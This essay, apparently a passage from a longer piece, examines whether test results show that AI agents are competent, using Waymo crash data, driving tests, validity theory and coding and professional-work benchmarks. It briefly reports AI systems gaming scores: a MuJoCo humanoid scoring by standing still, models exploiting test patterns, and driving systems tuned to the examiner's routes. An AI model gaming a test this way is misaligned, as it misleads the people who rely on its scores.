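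Empty driving also makes the crash rate depend on which miles are counted. Suppose a robotaxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger. If it has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than a private car, it has only 64% fewer per mile of passenger travel. The total number of crashes in a city therefore also depends on how many extra miles robotaxis add.

The comparison may also favor Waymo because it runs modern cars, while the human baseline includes old ones without automatic braking. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested this with liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Limiting the baseline to newer cars therefore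 narrows the gap only slightly. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on police reports, although they measure liability as well as involvement in crashes.

### Where the operator chooses to drive

Waymo decides which cities to enter and when to stop operating. In the 7.1-million-mile study, its cars did not drive in heavy rain, thick fog or blowing sand, or on roads with limits above 50 mph. Weighting by location adjusts for the choice of streets, but it can't show how the cars would do in conditions they avoided.

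The records therefore support a claim about Waymo's cars in roughly the places and conditions where they have driven. Waymo could extend the claim by collecting new records. For example, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) published separate human crash rates for freeways so that researchers could later assess driverless cars there. People don't drive equally well everywhere either, but we rarely have to predict a licensed driver's performance from a record in four cities.

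Applying Waymo's record to other companies would be an even bigger mistake. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers, and found more crashes per mile for Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023, than for Waymo. Most companies do not publish their mileage, which, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), makes it impossible to know how often their cars crash.

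Because mileage data are missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead. We don't need to know how far a company's cars drove to see that unusually few of their crashes happened at intersections. Two companies with the same mix could still have very different crash rates, so this method can show where a system is relatively weak, but not whether it is safer than people.

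### Fatal crashes

Most people care more about fatal crashes than minor ones, but fatal crashes are too rare for a quick comparison. Goodall cites a 2016 estimate that 100 cars would have to drive non-stop for 12.5 years to show with 95% confidence that their fatal crash rate was no worse than the American average.

The institute's study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. We would expect about 1.1 at the human rate in the same areas. If Waymo's cars were as deadly as human drivers, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of seeing none, so the absence of fatal crashes was very weak evidence that they were safer.

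At the same human rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes, or somewhat fewer if Waymo's streets are slower. That should begin to make a comparison possible, but Waymo still says on its page that it has too few miles, and it does not show deaths separately. The best substitute so far is its combined count of crashes causing serious injury or death, which is 55 lower than expected. This combined count would not reveal a small increase in deaths if the system also prevented many serious injuries.

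Waymo also reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash to begin, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is helpful evidence, but it depends on how accurately the simulator models what people and cars would have done, much as a MuJoCo score depends on how accurately MuJoCo models physics.

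### The average driver and the careful driver

The human baseline in all these studies includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues say that using this baseline compares driverless cars with how people actually drive rather than how well a person could drive, and they consider both comparisons legitimate.

The choice of which human drivers to compare an agent against can reverse the conclusion. In an invented example, people crash 4 times per million miles on average, and impaired or distracted drivers account for 10% of the miles and 40% of the crashes. Everyone else then crashes about 2.7 times per million miles. An agent that crashes 3 times per million miles crashes 25% less often than the average driver but about 12% more often than drivers who are unimpaired and attentive.

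Waymo has compared its system in simulation with a model of a sober driver who always watches the road. It says it can't easily do the same with crash records, because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive. But Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% below the human average, and attentive drivers probably wouldn't match that. To do so, they would have to be in fewer than a fifth of all injury crashes, including those in which someone else hits them.

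Phil Koopman, a longtime researcher on self-driving car safety, argues for a stricter standard, the "careful and competent" driver. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) applies it to a crash in January 2026, when a child ran out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo braked but hit the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo's defenders said that a human driver would have reacted later and hit the child harder. Under Koopman's standard, the car's speed as it approached the school matters more than its reaction time. Children were arriving at school, cars were double-parked and a crossing guard was on duty, so a careful driver would have slowed down before any child appeared.

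The essay acknowledges the objection that nobody has defined "careful" precisely enough to program it. If investigators decide what was careful only after a crash, they can always say the car should have gone slower. The essay replies that the warning signs in Santa Monica were obvious beforehand, and that we already judge pilots and doctors by professional standards that leave room for discretion. It concedes more to the worry that operators would avoid complicated streets for fear of blame, and recommends that regulators say plainly that not every crash implies fault.

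A higher standard could also delay cars that are already safer than the drivers they would replace. But taken alone, this argument would justify any system that was safer than the average driver, no matter how it behaved around children. Kusano and other Waymo researchers write that a crash rate below the general population's does not by itself show that a system is free of unreasonable risk. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* also argues against judging by net risk alone, and considers legal and ethical questions too.

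I think the average driver is the right baseline for estimating whether replacing human miles with Waymo's would reduce injuries. But that comparison doesn't show whether a car drove carefully enough outside a particular school, because a system can have an excellent average and still handle one kind of situation badly. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than expected, which is reassuring, but that figure covers all streets and hours. Researchers could study driving near schools without waiting for more crashes by measuring how fast Waymo's cars and experienced bus drivers pass the same schools while children are arriving.

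## Does passing a test show the same thing about an agent as about a person?

In Great Britain, a learner who passes a theory test and then drives well for about 40 minutes may drive alone for decades. Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles without a fatal crash, and that was still very weak evidence that they were less deadly than human drivers. Much of this difference in standards is reasonable, because we know a lot about any learner before the test begins and much less about a new driving system.

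### How people show that they are competent

The driving test is only one part of how we judge drivers. Learners first practise on public roads next to an experienced driver. After the test, a British driver who gets six penalty points within two years loses the licence and has to qualify again, and insurers charge new drivers more until they build up a record. These precautions make sense, since people crash much more often in their first months of driving alone than later.

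Other professions also combine tests with supervision. Newly qualified doctors treat patients under senior colleagues for years. Airline pilots regularly practise engine failures in a simulator, which most will rarely or never have in flight. A pilot's ordinary track record probably doesn't include such an emergency, so it can't show how the pilot would handle one.

People also face consequences for their mistakes. A careless driver can die in a crash, or go to prison for killing someone else. A new driver therefore has strong reasons to keep driving carefully after passing the test. An agent has no comparable stake, although the company that runs it can lose money or its permit.

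A short test misses a lot by itself. Suppose a driver makes a dangerous mistake once every two hours on average. The chance of driving for 40 minutes without one is exp(−40/120), or about 72%. The test is still useful because the examiner can assume a great deal that it doesn't measure. For example, a candidate who can read a number plate 20 metres away can also recognise a pedestrian in a strange costume, and knows that a child may run after a ball.

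We can put this in numbers with Bayes' rule:

P(safe | passed) = P(passed | safe) × P(safe) / P(passed)

The figures in this example are invented.

| Candidates | Safe before the test | Safe ones who pass | Unsafe ones who pass | Safe among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners after a course of lessons | 70% | 90% | 30% | 88% |
| New driving systems | 10% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| New driving systems tuned to the test | 10% | 90% | 80% | 11% |

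Learners and new driving systems have the same pass rates in this example, but a pass is weaker evidence that a system is safe because a smaller share of the systems were safe to begin with. The evidence is weaker still if engineers have tuned the systems to the test, perhaps by running the examiner's routes thousands of times, so that most of the unsafe ones pass too. A learner can also rehearse the routes, but that practice will almost always make them a better driver in general.

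The same reasoning can favour the agent. If earlier versions of a driving system have an excellent record, the next version may be more likely to be safe than a 17-year-old is. How much more likely depends on what the company changed. A person who passes on Monday is much the same driver on Tuesday, whereas a company can replace an agent's software overnight. Every copy of an agent also shares its weaknesses, so a whole fleet may misjudge the same kind of junction. (Engineers can fix the whole fleet at once too, which nobody can do with teenagers.)

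### From a score to performance in the world

Michael Kane, an American researcher on educational testing, treats validity as a matter of argument. To get from a test result to a conclusion about someone, we have to make several inferences, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Scoring turns what the test-taker did into an observed score. It requires a sensible rule that the scorer applies accurately.
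2. Generalisation leads from the observed score to the expected score, which is the average the test-taker would get over many versions of the same test, on other days and with other questions or examiners.
3. Extrapolation leads from the expected score to performance in the world.

A decision, such as whether to grant a licence, needs a further argument about how good performance must be. Strong evidence for one inference can't make up for a lack of evidence for another.

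| | Scoring | Generalisation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari score | exact, but points may not reward the task a person would assume | holds for the same game, but often fails after a small change | little reason to expect success at anything else |
| MuJoCo walking score | exact, but a humanoid can earn almost 5,000 points by standing still | holds for nearly identical upright starts, but a small push may topple the body | weak without varied training and tests on a physical robot |
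| Driving test taken by a person | depends on the examiner's judgement | rests on one drive, with that day's traffic and nerves | fairly strong for ordinary driving, because the roads are real and the candidate has ordinary human abilities |
| Driving test taken by an agent | depends on the examiner's judgement | can be strong if the agent repeats the test on many routes | weak without separate evidence of the abilities that examiners assume in people |

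The simulated tests measure performance more precisely than the driving test does. A computer counts points perfectly and can repeat a game a million times, so researchers can find an agent's expected score almost exactly. But repeating the game more times would not help them extrapolate from that score to what the agent can do outside the game.

Researchers can check directly whether people's test scores predict their later performance. Universities compare admission scores with students' later grades, and employers compare hiring test scores with later performance at work. Those checks apply to people like those who took the tests. An agent that matches a good student's mark on a law exam may lack something nearly all good students have, such as the habit of noticing that a client has left out an important fact.

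### Testing unfamiliar minds

Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it accurately measures the general ability it is supposed to measure. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture from 2025, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that an exam can have construct validity for people and lack it for AI systems. A language model may have seen the questions in training, pieced together an answer from similar questions, or found a pattern in the test that people wouldn't use. She recommends borrowing methods from scientists who study babies and animals, and offers six principles:

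1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in other minds.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust.
4. Ask how the test-taker gets its answers.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Study the errors, and take negative results seriously.

She illustrates control experiments with Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine, and he could perform even when his trainer was absent. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans couldn't answer if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans got the answers right by watching for tiny changes in the questioner's expression and stopping when he saw them. This was a real skill,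 but it was no use to anyone who didn't already know the answer.

Psychologists apply the same suspicion to people. In 2007, researchers reported that infants prefer a puppet that helps another puppet up a hill to one that pushes it down. Five years later, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced only when it was helped. When the second group made it bounce after being pushed down instead, infants preferred the puppet that pushed it. The first group's lead author challenged that result in 2015, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks that AI researchers too rarely challenge and retest results in this way.

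She and a colleague tested the third principle on puzzles in which letters change according to a rule, such as abc becoming abd. People did about as well when the researchers shuffled the alphabet, while the GPT models they tested did substantially worse. The altered Atari games exposed the same kind of fragility. Those GPT models are now old, so the result is more useful as an argument for varying test items than as evidence about current systems.

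Mitchell's group also asked people and three reasoning models to explain their answers to ConceptARC, a set of simple coloured-grid puzzles. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. Some of the models' unintended rules used the numbers that encoded the colours, which people never saw. If a model gets the right answer that way, we can't expect it to succeed when the same idea appears without the numbers. A stated rule may not be how a solver found the answer, but the models' rules almost always matched the grids they produced, right or wrong.

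### Code that passes its tests

Software is a good area for checking extrapolation, because many benchmarks use real problems from open-source projects. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent gets a description of a bug or missing feature, and automatic tests check its changes to the code. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether other people can read the code and keep it working.

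METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. All four passing submissions had inadequate tests of their own, and three of them had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, so the agent had done a good part of the work.

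A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used real maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes across three projects, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a rate of 34% would get 50%. After this correction, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24 percentage points below their scores on the automatic tests, and about half of the changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to accept. The gap would have been 35 points if METR had assumed that maintainers accept all human work.

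Some rejected changes were faulty only in style, while others broke other code or failed to solve the problem. METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The agents had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now several generations old.

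Automatic tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. This suggests that overly strict tests explain little of METR's result, though the sample is too small to rule out such tests being common across the whole benchmark.

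Newer benchmarks are meant to include maintainers' standards in the score. In FrontierCode, a change must satisfy hidden tests and a scoring guide that maintainers wrote. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a submission that fails any essential criterion gets zero. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reported that even the most capable models struggled with the benchmark. Cognition created FrontierCode and sells a coding agent, so it would help if someone without a product to sell repeated the work.

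### Research questions

Reviewers can judge code fairly quickly, but research is harder to judge because part of the skill lies in deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The researchers who wrote those two papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were reviewing for the conference.

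Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to graphics processors. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the project's collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

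The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' early ideas, then dropped them after small, unconvincing experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

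Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness. That agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, the opposite of the first agent's mistake, but it repeated many of the first agent's other mistakes. It also found a realistic dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial ones. The repeat makes it less likely that a faulty harness caused the failures.

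The study covers only two research questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Perhaps the biggest gap is that no people took the same test. The original authors had worked for months, and we don't know how a capable doctoral student would have done with six days and the same budget. Kirgis and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't have helped the agents, which is plausible given how much the agents left unused. The study therefore shows that the agents failed to produce good research, but it doesn't show how many people would have failed too.

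### Freelance projects and professional tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that clients might pay freelancers to do. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

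The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Anthropic's Fable 5. (The Decoder gives 16.1%.) Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. These agents also had better harnesses than the earlier ones, so the models alone may not account for the whole increase.

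The standard for each project is the finished work of a freelancer who was paid to do it. A second freelancer would presumably fall short of that standard on some projects, just as METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes, so we shouldn't read 15.8% as the agent's share of a typical freelancer's ability. If a second freelancer matched the first on 60% of projects, an agent at 15.8% would be about a quarter of the way to the human level rather than a sixth.

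Agents look much better on *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), which covers tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In updated results, experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's in about 74% of comparisons. Two equally good professionals would each score somewhat above 50% by this measure, because ties count for both.

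GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use different tasks and models, so neither result refutes the other, even though the first could be used to argue that AI has overtaken professionals and the second that it can barely do their jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. They also note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores wouldn't show that an agent could take over a whole profession. In these tasks, someone has already worked out what the client wants, which can be a large part of a professional's job.

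More recent models still fail many professional tasks. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, the best system passed 45.9%. GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%, despite its near-perfect score with OpenAI's memory features on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize itself calls the ARC-AGI-3 games narrow. The leaderboard for *Agents' Last Exam* has no human result, so we can't tell how many of its tasks one person could do.

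### Do agents with better scores do better work?

Benchmark scores are still informative despite these gaps. The single capability number that Ho and colleagues derived from many benchmarks predicted METR's time horizons well. Models that lead on benchmarks also tend to do more of the realistic work. For example, successive records on the Remote Labor Index mostly came from newer and generally stronger models. A company with only benchmark scores to go on would do much better choosing a model from 2026 than one from 2024.

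Human tests are imperfect too. Research on hiring usually finds a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 between a good selection test and later job performance. With a correlation of 0.4 and normally distributed results, someone in the top half on the test has about a 63% chance of being in the top half at work. That is useful to an employer with hundreds of applicants, but it still means that about 37% of the people in the top half on the test end up in the bottom half at work. These correlations are hard to measure, because employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done.

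Expert judgement can also be unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Requiring an agent's test to predict its work perfectly would set a standard that no human exam meets.

So the case for taking benchmarks seriously is a good one. Its weakness is that much of the evidence comes from comparing older models with newer ones. Nearly everything about AI models has improved over time, so almost any two tests will show a strong correlation. In this invented example, two companies each release one model a year:

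| Year | Model | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | First company | 20 | 35 |
| 2024 | Second company | 30 | 25 |
| 2025 | First company | 50 | 65 |
| 2025 | Second company | 60 | 55 |
| 2026 | First company | 80 | 95 |
| 2026 | Second company | 90 | 85 |

Across all six models, the correlation between the tests is 0.92. But within each year, the model that did better on Test A did worse on Test B. Someone who used Test A to choose between the two 2026 models would pick the worse one for the work that Test B measures.

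METR's study of maintainers contains a mild real example of models with similar test results but different code quality. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out within a few months of one another in 2025 and passed the automatic tests on 61, 60 and 63 of the 95 problems, respectively. Those results would have given a developer little reason to prefer any of them, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models at code quality.

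The evidence for human exams usually comes from people who apply at about the same time, so a shared trend over time can't produce the correlation. To get similar evidence for agents, researchers could compare models released within a few months of one another. They could also train one copy of a model to do better on Test A and see whether it improves on Test B. If it doesn't, the training has raised the Test A score without raising the wider ability the score was supposed to indicate.

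A shared trend may be enough for a rough forecast of what next year's models will do, as long as whatever drives both scores continues. It is much weaker evidence about one system, especially if the developer trained that system on tasks like those in the test.

### Testing people and agents together

In most of these tests the agent works alone, although many people who use agents correct them and split the work with them. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that researchers should put more effort into measuring how well people and AI systems perform together. They worry that comparing an AI system with a person when each works alone pushes companies towards replacing workers, and neglects abilities such as asking a good question or admitting uncertainty.

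An agent's score on its own can be a poor guide to its value in a team. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which a more accurate AI could make the team's results worse because people found it harder to judge when to trust it. The division of work also matters. In a study of creative work, non-experts got closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when it wrote the main text for them.

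One proposed first experiment would compare four ways of fixing real problems from open-source projects: a software developer alone, an AI alone, both working at the same time, and both taking turns. Researchers would measure code quality and time taken, and check whether the developers accepted the right suggestions and could solve new problems unaided afterwards.

A study of human-agent teams should also test the person and the agent working alone. Suppose a person alone solves 60% of the problems, the agent alone solves 70%, and the two together solve 68%. The team scores eight percentage points higher than the person but two points lower than the agent. An employer who saw only the comparison with the person might think the team was the best arrangement.

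Team tests are slow and expensive, and their results depend on how skilled the participants are at working with AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose cheap solo tests for basic screening, simulated human partners for rapid development, and real participants for systems close to release. They accept that a driverless car needs thorough testing on its own, because it has no driver to correct it.

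For coding agents, a team test would remove one unfairness in METR's study, since the agents could respond to a maintainer's comments as human developers do. METR has also run trials in which experienced developers did some of their work with AI and some without, and models from early 2025 slowed them down. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer models appear to speed developers up, but the trials have become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study, presumably because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. If the people who benefit most from AI won't work without it, researchers will find it increasingly hard to measure what people can do alone.
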